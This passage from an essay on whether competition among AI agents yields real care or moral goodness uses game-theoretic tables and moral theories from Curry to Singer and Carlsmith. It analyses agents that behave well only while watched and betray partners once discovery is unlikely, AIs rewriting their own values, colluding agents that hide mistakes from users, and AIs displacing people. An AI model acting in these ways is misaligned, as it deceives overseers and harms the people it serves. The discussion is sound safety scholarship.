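where B is the probability it gives to the partner having the same values as itself. If helping takes 1 from the agent and gives the partner 3, helping is worth 3B − 1, so the agent helps when B is above one third.

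Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who has just met Alice. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, a 25 per cent chance that she is selfish and a 25 per cent chance that she is an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. If each action has a 2.5 per cent chance of error, the model's formulas give these results.

| What Alice does first | Bob's estimate of B | Value of helping Alice | Bob's choice |
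|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.5 | Help |
| Helps | 66% | 1.0 | Help |
| Refuses | 2% | −0.9 | Refuse |

Bob also considers what Alice knows. If she refuses to help him after he has refused to help her, he recognises that she may be a reciprocator responding to his refusal.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested these agents in games whose players and payoffs changed every time, so no agent could rely on a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. In populations of ten that also included selfish and altruistic agents, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they were still the most common at error rates just below 30 per cent. They also did well when agents met only once but could watch each other, unless observers misread 7.5 per cent or more of the actions. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they beat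 tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and an extortionate strategy under most conditions. Reciprocators could tolerate two to three times as many errors as these older strategies, which stopped cooperating at error rates above 10 per cent.

The "care" in this model is B, the weight Bob gives to Alice's payoff. It resembles psychological altruism in one respect, since Bob helps Alice because her payoff is part of what he is trying to maximise, not in order to be repaid. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognises as its own type. If Bob became sure that Alice was an unconditional altruist, B would fall to almost zero and he would stop helping her, much as PrudentBot doesn't help programs that help everyone.

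The model also leaves out an important competitor, a patient selfish agent that would help for as long as its reputation was valuable. The selfish agents in the model take the highest payoff in each game without considering how their partners will react later. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a reciprocator's behaviour "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", and that others would soon notice an impostor that defected a few times. But noticing after a few defections would not protect a partner from an impostor that needed to defect only once.

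### The argument that kindness is a human peculiarity

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave four reasons to doubt that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to value kindness for its own sake. He was answering people who think this might happen. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, partly because people can often detect those who don't care about them.

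- **Other traits can do the same work.** Kindness helped human ancestors to form alliances and win trust. A record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or an immediate merger with potential allies could do this too.
- **Human kindness has many particular details.** They include how far people adopt one another's goals, how long their patience lasts and what they count as cheating. An AI that settled these matters differently might not be kind in any sense people would recognise. Power corrupts people in familiar ways, but it might corrupt an AI in ways that nobody knew to guard against.
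- **Empathy may depend on how human brains work.** People may use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining another person's pain is itself painful. An AI might understand people through entirely separate machinery.
- **Kindness might not survive reflection.** An AI might notice that it is kind only when it can see a smiling person. It could resolve the inconsistency by being kind to everyone, or by dropping kindness altogether.

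Game-theoretic evidence best supports the point that traits other than care can produce cooperation. Reputation, inspection and merging all do so, and AIs may be better at all three than people. It is less clear that the point about empathy applies to language models. They learn from human writing, which could give them some of the relevant details, but writing about empathy does not require the mechanisms that produce it in people.

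Reflection could also make an AI kinder. Soares gives the example of someone who enjoys sneering at opponents, has a slight doubt about it and eventually stops. He acknowledges that his specific scenarios are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how minds resolve internal conflicts can lead to very different values.

### Friendship, habits and plans

A commenter on Millidge's talk, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that Millidge had conflated two distinctions. The first is between valuing friendship for its own sake and acting like a friend to achieve some other goal. The second divides people who act like friends for some other goal into those who do it out of habit, having worked out long ago that it helps, and those who work this out each time.

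Millidge's rules of thumb are habits in this sense, and the commenter thought that habits disappear quickly when they stop being useful. As a child, the commenter habitually asked their parents for lifts, but stopped when they grew older. People who switch from flat shoes to high heels soon learn a new way of walking. A habitual cooperator might therefore take a little longer than a calculating one to think of betraying an ally, but neither would be a real friend. The commenter thought innate drives such as affection were much more durable.

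The argument from limited computation has a serious problem here. It explains why agents would follow cooperative rules, but an agent can follow a rule without valuing what the rule protects. The argument is stronger if selection builds the rule into the agent's basic goals, as it seems to have done with human affection. Another commenter pointed out that, in that case, care comes first and leads to cooperation.

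The first commenter also wrote that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, but replied that competition can produce goodness, though not always, and that it did so in human evolution. Millidge added that even if AIs tend to cooperate, their cooperation need not include people or reflect the values people consider good.

The philosopher Grace Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, holds that large language models cannot care about anyone for that person's own sake, so people's relationships with them are not friendships. If this is right, a language model that passed every test of loyalty would still not be a friend. The claim leaves open whether some other kind of AI could care in this way.

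### Care that goes further than it pays

The philosopher Richard Joyce pointed out in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that selection favours psychological mechanisms, and that a mechanism can produce behaviour that is not adaptive. People whose ancestors lived mostly among relatives might have inherited a tendency to help whoever was nearby, which would lead them to help strangers in a city. Their concern would be real even though it evolved because it once benefited their families. AI agents could similarly come to care about people who can do nothing for them.

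Whether continued selection would remove this extra care depends on how well agents can tell useful partners from everyone else. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests for help, 95 from partners who will repay it and 5 from outsiders who can't. It gains a net 2 each time it helps a partner and loses 1 each time it helps an outsider.

| Agent | Partners helped | Outsiders helped | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
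| Helps everyone | 95 | 5 | 185 |
| Refuses outsiders, and 3% of partners by mistake | 92.15 | 0 | 184.3 |
| Refuses outsiders, and 1% of partners by mistake | 94.05 | 0 | 188.1 |

The agent that helps everyone does best when the error rate is 3 per cent, but selection favours refusing outsiders when it is 1 per cent. Reed warblers face a similar trade-off. Many throw cuckoo eggs out of their nests, but a warbler that is too suspicious may throw out its own eggs.

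AI agents with good records and cheap computing might make few such mistakes, so selection could reduce their care for outsiders faster than it has reduced people's. One of Millidge's commenters argued that because humans are willing to cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them, selfish agents that copy themselves quickly could exploit them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general problem in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* The hardest case he considers is that good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values.

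### When betrayal becomes safe

The difference between care and useful behaviour matters most when an agent can betray a partner safely. For example, two AI agents might each earn 2 per round from working with a partner, with a 90 per cent chance of another round each time. The rest of the relationship then has an expected value of 18 to each agent. Each agent can take 10 from its partner, who would lose 30 because of the disruption. If the partner finds out, the relationship ends.

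The calculating agent considers only its own payoff. The caring agent also counts the partner's immediate loss, at half the weight of its own.

| Chance that the partner finds out | Value of betrayal to the calculating agent | Value of betrayal to the caring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −6.2 | −21.2 |
| 60% | −0.8 | −15.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −14 |
| 0% | 10 | −5 |

The agents behave identically until the chance of discovery falls below about 56 per cent. Years of honest dealing under close supervision would not show which agent was which. Asking them might not help, since the reasons that language models give may not reflect how they decide. An agent that cared only weakly, giving its partner's loss a weight of 0.2, would still betray the partner if there were no chance of discovery, because it would value the betrayal at 10 − 6 = 4.

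Which of the two agents selection favours depends on how often safe opportunities arise. Suppose the calculating agent uses computing worth 0.02 per round to look for them. If one appears every 1,000 rounds, the agent gains an average of 0.01 per round from taking them, so the caring agent does slightly better. If one appears every 100 rounds, the gain is 0.1 per round and the calculating agent wins. Long periods without safe opportunities therefore favour the caring agent a little, or at least let it survive, while a sudden loss of supervision favours the calculating agent.

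### Which features of AI favour care

More efficient computing favours agents that look for safe betrayals. If computing became ten times more efficient in the example, looking for them would take only 0.002 per round and would be worthwhile even if one appeared only once every 1,000 rounds. An agent could also save computation by checking only when the stakes were high.

Inspection can favour agents that care about others if it reveals motives. If partners identified the calculating agent in one round in a hundred and refused to work with it in that round, it would lose an average of 0.02 per round, more than the 0.01 it could gain from rare betrayals. But inspection could just as well favour a selfish agent that had bound itself to FairBot's code.

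Any motive is less permanent in an agent that can be redesigned quickly. Human affection changes slowly because people cannot rewrite their own drives, but an AI that found its concern for outsiders unprofitable might remove it in its next version. Its developers could restore the concern if they noticed the loss and still controlled the design.

How developers train AIs may matter more than any of these. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes expects future superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers invent new techniques. He imagines an optimist objecting that people and language models are evidence that intelligent agents need not be ruthless. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes attributes the danger to systems that choose actions mainly through planning and reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful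 actions. He thinks the argument does not fully apply to today's language models because they mostly learn by imitating human writing.

In a forum comment, Byrnes called training the main reason to expect ruthless AI and competition between AIs the second. He was somewhat optimistic about competition, but mostly because he expected one superintelligence to defeat all its rivals before competition could make AIs more ruthless. Whether that AI cared about anyone would then depend mainly on how its makers had trained it.

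## Whether cooperativeness amounts to moral goodness

Suppose selection or training did produce AI agents that sincerely cared about their partners. Whether those agents would be morally good depends on what moral goodness is. Some scholars think morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and on their view a society of cooperative AIs would already have most of morality. Others think morality also includes duties to beings that have no part in the cooperation.

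### Curry's morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has developed the theory of morality as cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and predicted that people everywhere would call them good. They tested this on an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies around the world. In 3,460 paragraphs, they found 962 cases in which a paragraph showed what people thought of one of the seven behaviours. People approved in 961 of them. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who by one account admired open theft because it showed dominance.

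| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Possible counterpart among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | Helping copies of the same model |
| Helping one's group | 73% | Siding with the company's own fleet |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | Rewarding helpers and punishing cheats |
| Being brave | 53% | Accepting deletion to protect the fleet |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | Deferring to stronger systems |
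| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | Splitting contested computing power |
| Respecting property | 90% | Leaving other agents' accounts alone |

The method partly explains the near-perfect score. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. They did not record how strongly people held a value, or which value took priority when two conflicted. The evidence on dividing resources came from only nine societies. Most importantly, the coders looked for approval of cooperation, so the study could not show that morality contains nothing else.

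Several critics, whose comments appeared with Curry and colleagues' paper, thought that morality includes more than cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of the dead, and to the wrongness of hitting someone. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents deals that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues replied that many such rules may turn out to concern cooperation. For example, infidelity breaks a contract between partners, and careful disposal of corpses protects public health. Each reply is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can find a cooperative purpose behind almost any rule.

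The theory would count a society of AIs as moral if its members followed rules like those in the table. People could fare badly in such a society. Curry and colleagues describe fairness as a solution to bargaining, in which shares may depend on bargaining power and be equal only when the parties are equally strong. If people had 1 per cent of the bargaining power, a "fair" division could give them 1 per cent of the resources. Smith and Kurzban also cited an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the other preferred equal shares. AIs that did most of the world's work might likewise favour dividing resources by work done.

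Curry and colleagues consider cooperation wrong when it damages a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Pricing agents that collude also fail this test, since their customers are trading partners. But harming a being that has nothing to offer damages no larger cooperation, so the test gives no reason to condemn it. Curry and colleagues also predict that people will regard harm in purely competitive situations, including some conflicts between groups, as morally neutral.

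*Eigenism* (2026) applies a similar view to people and AIs together. It describes morality as a set of principles that spread because they make mutually beneficial dealings more reliable. Symmetry helps a principle spread, since other agents have little reason to endorse an asymmetrical one such as "everyone should help me". However, "every AI should help every other AI" is symmetrical among AIs, so it would fail to spread only if people's endorsement also mattered.

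One response is to define morality in terms of harmony, a concept from Native American thought, instead of cooperation. *Decolonizing the Demarcation of the Ethical* proposes this partly because harmony leaves room for moral concern about animals, plants and ecosystems.

### Gauthier's morality as rational agreement

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of self-interest. This seems contradictory if rationality means pursuing one's own interest as effectively as possible. But in situations like the donation game, everyone does worse when each player pursues its own interest directly. Gauthier argued that rational agents would therefore agree to constraints, and that those constraints are the rules of morality. He assumed agents that take no interest in one another's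 interests, as Margaret Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, so on his theory AIs could be moral without any affection for each other.

Agents also need a reason to keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. Gauthier distinguished constrained maximisers, which keep fair agreements with partners they expect to do the same, from straightforward maximisers, which break agreements whenever they would gain by it. He assumed that others can judge an agent's disposition better than chance, though not perfectly.

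Suppose a population is split evenly between the two types, and agents play the donation game once with b = 3 and c = 1. Constrained maximisers help only partners they believe are constrained maximisers.

| Two constrained maximisers recognise each other | A constrained maximiser mistakes a cheat for its own type | Constrained maximiser's average payoff | Straightforward maximiser's average payoff |
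|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Being moral is therefore rational only among agents that can read one another well enough. AIs might meet this condition more easily than people do.

Applied to AIs, Gauthier's standard would be stricter than Curry's in two ways. First, an agent that watched for a safe chance to cheat would not be moral, however long it behaved well. Second, the terms of the agreement would matter, because Gauthier did not let a party bargain from advantages it had gained by making others worse off. An agent that demanded payment for not destroying someone's data would not have made a moral agreement.

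The weak point of this kind of morality is whom it excludes. Gauthier accepted that it leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, because others have nothing to gain from an agreement with them. If AIs came to need nothing from people, all people would be in the same position. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, rejects the common idea that contract theories must exclude all beings that cannot make express agreements. That would not help people in dealings with powerful AIs, because people can already make such agreements, and on Gauthier's theory the AIs would still have no reason to offer them one.

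A defender of Gauthier can answer that people remain free to care about animals even if morality does not require it. But then people would treat animals well because they care about them, not because of the agreement. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* discusses theories of morality as mutual advantage alongside older excuses for cruelty, such as the doctrines that animals lack souls or are unconscious mechanisms.

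### Kitcher's ethics as social technology

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) leaves more room for moral concern for outsiders. On his account, early humans cared about one another enough to live in small bands, but their concern was limited and unreliable. Its lapses, which he called "altruism failures", caused conflict, so the bands worked out rules that made people respond to each other's needs even when their sympathy failed. Kitcher therefore saw ethics as a technology for remedying altruism failures, and he counted a change in the rules as progress if it remedied them better. The abolition of slavery was one of his examples.

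On Kitcher's account, the moral rules in a society of AIs would be those that repaired failures of concern for others. This has odd results at both extremes. Copies that shared all their goals would have no such failures, so they would need no ethics. AIs with no concern for anyone would have nothing to repair. They might still adopt rules against cheating, but those rules would resemble a commercial code more than ethics as he describes it.

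In Kitcher's theory, ignoring someone's needs can be an altruism failure even if that person has nothing to offer. AIs that neglect people can therefore be wrong by his theory, provided that people's needs count. His standard for settling such questions is a discussion that includes all humans and whose participants care about one another. AIs could copy this method but hold the discussion only among themselves, leaving out the people it was meant to include.

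### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Curry and Kitcher rely on the origins or functions of moral rules to explain what morality is. In *When Evolutionary Game Theory Explains Morality, What Does It Explain?* (2000), the philosopher Justin D'Arms asked how much such accounts can explain. In one well-known model, two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Populations often evolve to demand half. This explains equal division, but agents that divide a cake equally need not think that unequal division is unfair. D'Arms argued that an explanation of morality also has to cover things other than behaviour, such as people's disposition to feel guilt and to blame one another. Bloom made the related point against Curry that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong.

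Even a complete explanation of a norm would leave open whether anyone should follow it. The AI agents that fined each other for telling users about mistakes had a stable rule with an evolutionary explanation. Even if the agents felt guilty about breaking it, the rule would still be bad for their users. People need a standard that does not depend on how the rule arose in order to criticise it.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as morality. *Morality and Rationality* quotes a biologist's definition of morality as a suite of "other-regarding behaviors" that regulate life in social groups, and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's claim that moral concepts originate entirely in reason. Cooperative AIs might easily meet the biologist's definition without meeting Kant's standard at all. *Questioning origins* argues that theories about the evolution of morality rest on ethical assumptions,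 for example about which emotions count as moral. Similarly, anyone who defined morality as cooperation would find every population of cooperative AIs moral by definition.

### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought that he does what duty requires, but that his action has no moral worth because he does not do it out of duty. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that keeps its promises only because doing so benefits it.

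A contribution to *Sorell vs Rowlands*, an IAI debate about morality in animals, also requires "the right results for the right reasons". It adds that those reasons often concern people with no special connection to one's own interests. On this view, caring about one's partners would meet only part of the requirement.

Kant, stricter still, thought that helping others out of natural sympathy deserves praise but has no true moral worth, because it depends on a feeling that might disappear. Many philosophers find this too harsh, but his argument has some force for AIs, whose affection might not survive the next round of selection or retraining. Alger and Weibull compared their *Homo moralis* agents to Kant's ideal, but these agents do not meet his standard either, because the weight they give to their universal rule depends on how often they meet their own type.

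Someone who judges actions by their consequences would say that the customers get a fair price whatever the shopkeeper's motive. On this view, his motive matters only because it affects what he will do when cheating becomes safe.

### Equal concern for all who can suffer

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, no matter whose they are. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Its pain does not count for less because of its species, or because it has little intelligence or bargaining power. An agent that could give up 1 to spare an outsider a loss of 5 should therefore do so, even if nobody will repay it or find out.

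Moral goodness can require a great deal. In *Practical ethics*, Singer suggests that people in rich countries give 10 per cent of their income to the distant poor, who mostly cannot repay them. He considers this more than a token amount but not so much that only saints could give it, though he admits that any figure is arbitrary.

Competition among AIs could quickly remove agents that followed this advice. Suppose two lineages are equally productive and leave copies in proportion to the resources they keep, but one gives 10 per cent of its resources to outsiders. If the generous lineage starts as 90 per cent of the population, its share falls to 10 per cent in about 42 rounds of copying. By Singer's standard, the population would become morally worse even if its members always cooperated perfectly with one another.

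### What evolution implies about moral beliefs

A defender of cooperative AIs might object that Singer's standard is only a human opinion, and that evolution shaped human opinions. Philosophers call this kind of challenge an evolutionary debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates it with a thought experiment adapted from Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the person is no longer justified in holding it.

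In debunking arguments, philosophers compare natural selection to the pill. They claim that selection shaped human values but does not track moral truth, and they conclude that those values lack justification. Joyce argued that moral judgement evolved because it fostered cooperation, so people would make moral judgements whether or not there were any moral truths. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that knowing moral truths would not have helped human ancestors to reproduce. She concluded that if moral truths exist independently of people's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolved values matched them.

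These arguments apply equally to AIs. If competition shapes an AI's moral beliefs, it favors those that help the AI spread, so the AI has no better justification for them than people have for theirs. If the AI learned its morals from human writing, it inherited beliefs already open to the same challenge. Agreement between evolved AIs and people would add little support for their shared beliefs, because similar problems of cooperation could lead both to the same rules whether or not the rules were true.

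Proponents could reply to Street's problem by saying that moral facts are facts about cooperation, so selection for cooperation would track moral truth. *The promises and pitfalls of cooperation centred approaches to morality* describes philosophers who claim that this solves the problem, and then raises doubts about their approach. In the argument about AIs, the reply is circular because it defends the goodness of cooperative AIs by assuming that goodness consists of cooperation.

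Street, however, took her argument as a reason to think that moral truths depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. If so, AIs whose attitudes differ from human ones might have different moral truths. They could be good by their own standards even if people had good reason, by human standards, to resist them.

Some debunking arguments apply only to particular values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoistic values but not the value of universal benevolence. Selection explains why people favour themselves and their families more easily than it explains why anyone would think that a stranger's suffering matters just as much. If this is right, competition among AIs would tend to remove the moral belief that best withstands debunking. The argument is not decisive, since concern for strangers might be a by-product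 of concern for relatives. A similar argument counts against people's tendency to favour their own species, and it would count equally against AIs' favouring AIs.

Debunking arguments remain very controversial, and Dale and Saad consider the versions that target all moral beliefs the least plausible. But they point out that even a mistaken debunking argument could lead an AI to change its values. An AI with kind values might read that evolution explains kindness and decide to give up those values.

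### Whether reasoning would widen concern

Singer offered a more hopeful account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People first cared about their families and tribes, then extended their concern to other nations and races, and to some extent to animals. He thought reasoning drove much of this change. Someone who has to justify an action to others must give reasons those others can accept, and such reasons tend to apply beyond the group that first used them. Reasoning of this kind might lead very intelligent AIs to extend their concern further than people have.

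Hendrycks argued that people could rely on this for their safety only if three premises were all true.

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
2. The true claims are good for people if AIs act on them.
3. AIs that know what is right will act on it.

If the three premises are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 per cent.

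To show why the second premise might fail, Hendrycks considered several moral theories that AIs could adopt. A powerful utilitarian AI might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that produce more pleasure from the same resources. An AI that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, yet do little to help them flourish. John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of society without knowing what place they will have in it. This could protect people if AIs imagined that they might turn out to be human, but AIs might not consider that possibility, just as people who try the exercise rarely imagine that they might turn out to be cows.

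The second premise is about human safety, and an AI could be morally good without being safe for humans. If utilitarianism is true, an AI that replaced humanity might be doing the right thing. People who hope that AIs will be morally good often assume that such AIs would also be good for them, but one doesn't guarantee the other.

Competition matters most for the third premise. People often know what is right and do something else, and AIs might too. An AI whose reasoning led it to help outsiders would also have to compete with AIs that had not reached that conclusion, or had reached it and ignored it.

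### Goods other than good conduct

Even if AIs behaved well towards everyone, the world they made might lack much of what people value. The philosopher David Wong pointed out, in another comment on Curry's theory, that a worthwhile life can include beauty and the freedom to pursue one's own aims. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual partly for the performer's grace. Curry and colleagues agreed that people value such things but counted them as moral only if they involved cooperation, so by their definition a society could be entirely moral and contain no beauty or joy.

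One commenter on Millidge's talk made this point with corporations. Companies have identities and reputations and can keep agreements, and the commenter was glad of this because it makes coordination possible. But the commenter did not care about corporations for their own sake, and thought a world containing nothing else would be dead. A society of AIs with trust, coalitions and even something like affection could be dead in the same way if none of its members had any experiences.

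*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AIs without feelings could be full members of a political community. It draws on Rawls's idea that citizens need two "moral powers", a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing. An agent that behaves as if it has both can offer and accept justifications and take part in fair cooperation, whether or not it feels anything.

The two views are compatible. An agent could treat others justly even if nothing ever went well or badly for it, so a world of such agents would contain justice but no happiness.

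Much therefore depends on whether AIs can be conscious, and researchers disagree. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts two views. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin and colleagues found no obvious technical barrier to building AI systems with the properties that leading theories associate with consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

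### Carlsmith on whether goodness can compete

In *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether goods such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty and leisure would survive intense competition. He compares them to holidays in a demanding job, where the employer allows only enough time off to keep people working. If unconscious workers did the same work more cheaply, competition might eliminate consciousness too.

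Carlsmith separates the labour that people or AIs do from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He expects human labour to become uncompetitive in the long run. Human values could still shape the future if highly competitive AIs worked to promote them, so he asks whether good values would themselves be a handicap.

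The strategy-stealing assumption is the idea that agents with good values would not be at a competitive disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how they finally use them. Suppose two lineages of AIs start with equal resources, which grow by 10 per cent a round. If one lineage spends 5 per cent of its resources on art and leisure every round and its rival spends nothing, the rival is about 170 times as large after 100 rounds. If the first lineage postpones all such spending until the end, it keeps up. But an agent that wants to help people alive now cannot postpone all its spending, because they need food and protection now. An agent that refuses to lie or cause suffering also cannot copy a rival that does both.

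Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that values only growing and consuming resources. He calls such agents "locusts", though he came to regret the label. Hendrycks describes one way they could arise. If AIs can edit their own values and compete fiercely, those that value their own spread above everything else will tend to displace the rest.

Cooperation can solve many problems of competition, but not the problem of "locusts", agents that want to burn resources. Agents that would otherwise waste resources by racing for them can agree to go slowly, just as agents can gain by merging instead of fighting. An agent that wants to make people happy and an agent that wants to make paperclips would both prefer such an agreement, but a locust would not. Yet locusts might cooperate very well with one another whenever that helped them to grow.

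The remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful, which might require limits on reproduction, military power or space colonisation. Carlsmith finds this frightening as well. Whoever enforced the limits would need great power and foresight, and might produce tyranny or stagnation instead of protecting what is good.

He also gives reasons to think that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. The locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. They would also be conscious, if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. Cooperation might bring something like friendship, and competition might produce an endless variety of strategies, as it does in nature. He is less hopeful about beauty, because missiles are not especially beautiful, and about kindness, because people are often unkind to the weak.

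Locusts may never appear, and Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly unfair because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. A commenter on the talk estimated that there is about an 80 per cent chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, which would let good agents keep most of what they reached first. The commenter therefore estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith concludes that a locust world might be acceptable, in the way that some people find nature acceptable, but that the best futures would require limits on competition.

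### Three agents under five moral theories

The moral theories disagree most clearly about agents that differ in motive or in their treatment of outsiders. A sincere cooperator helps its peers because it cares about them, but ignores everyone else. A calculating cooperator behaves the same way because it benefits from doing so, and would cheat if it could do so safely. A helper of outsiders gives up 1 unit of benefit to provide 3 units to a being that can suffer and can never return the help.

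| Moral theory | Sincere cooperator | Calculating cooperator | Helper of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality as cooperation (Curry) | Good | Its cooperation is good; its cheating would be bad | Kind, but not clearly moral, since it solves no problem of cooperation |
| Morality as rational agreement (Gauthier) | Moral if it keeps fair agreements even when cheating would pay | Not moral, because it would break them | Free to help, but not required to |
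| Ethics as social technology (Kitcher) | Good to its peers; its neglect of outsiders may be an altruism failure | Follows useful rules without the concern they are meant to extend | An example of progress, if outsiders' needs count |
| Duty (Kant) | Praiseworthy, but without moral worth unless it acts from duty | Acts rightly for now, without moral worth | Has moral worth if it helps from duty |
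| Equal concern for all who can suffer (Singer) | Does some good, but wrongly ignores outsiders | Does the same good until cheating becomes safe | The best of the three |
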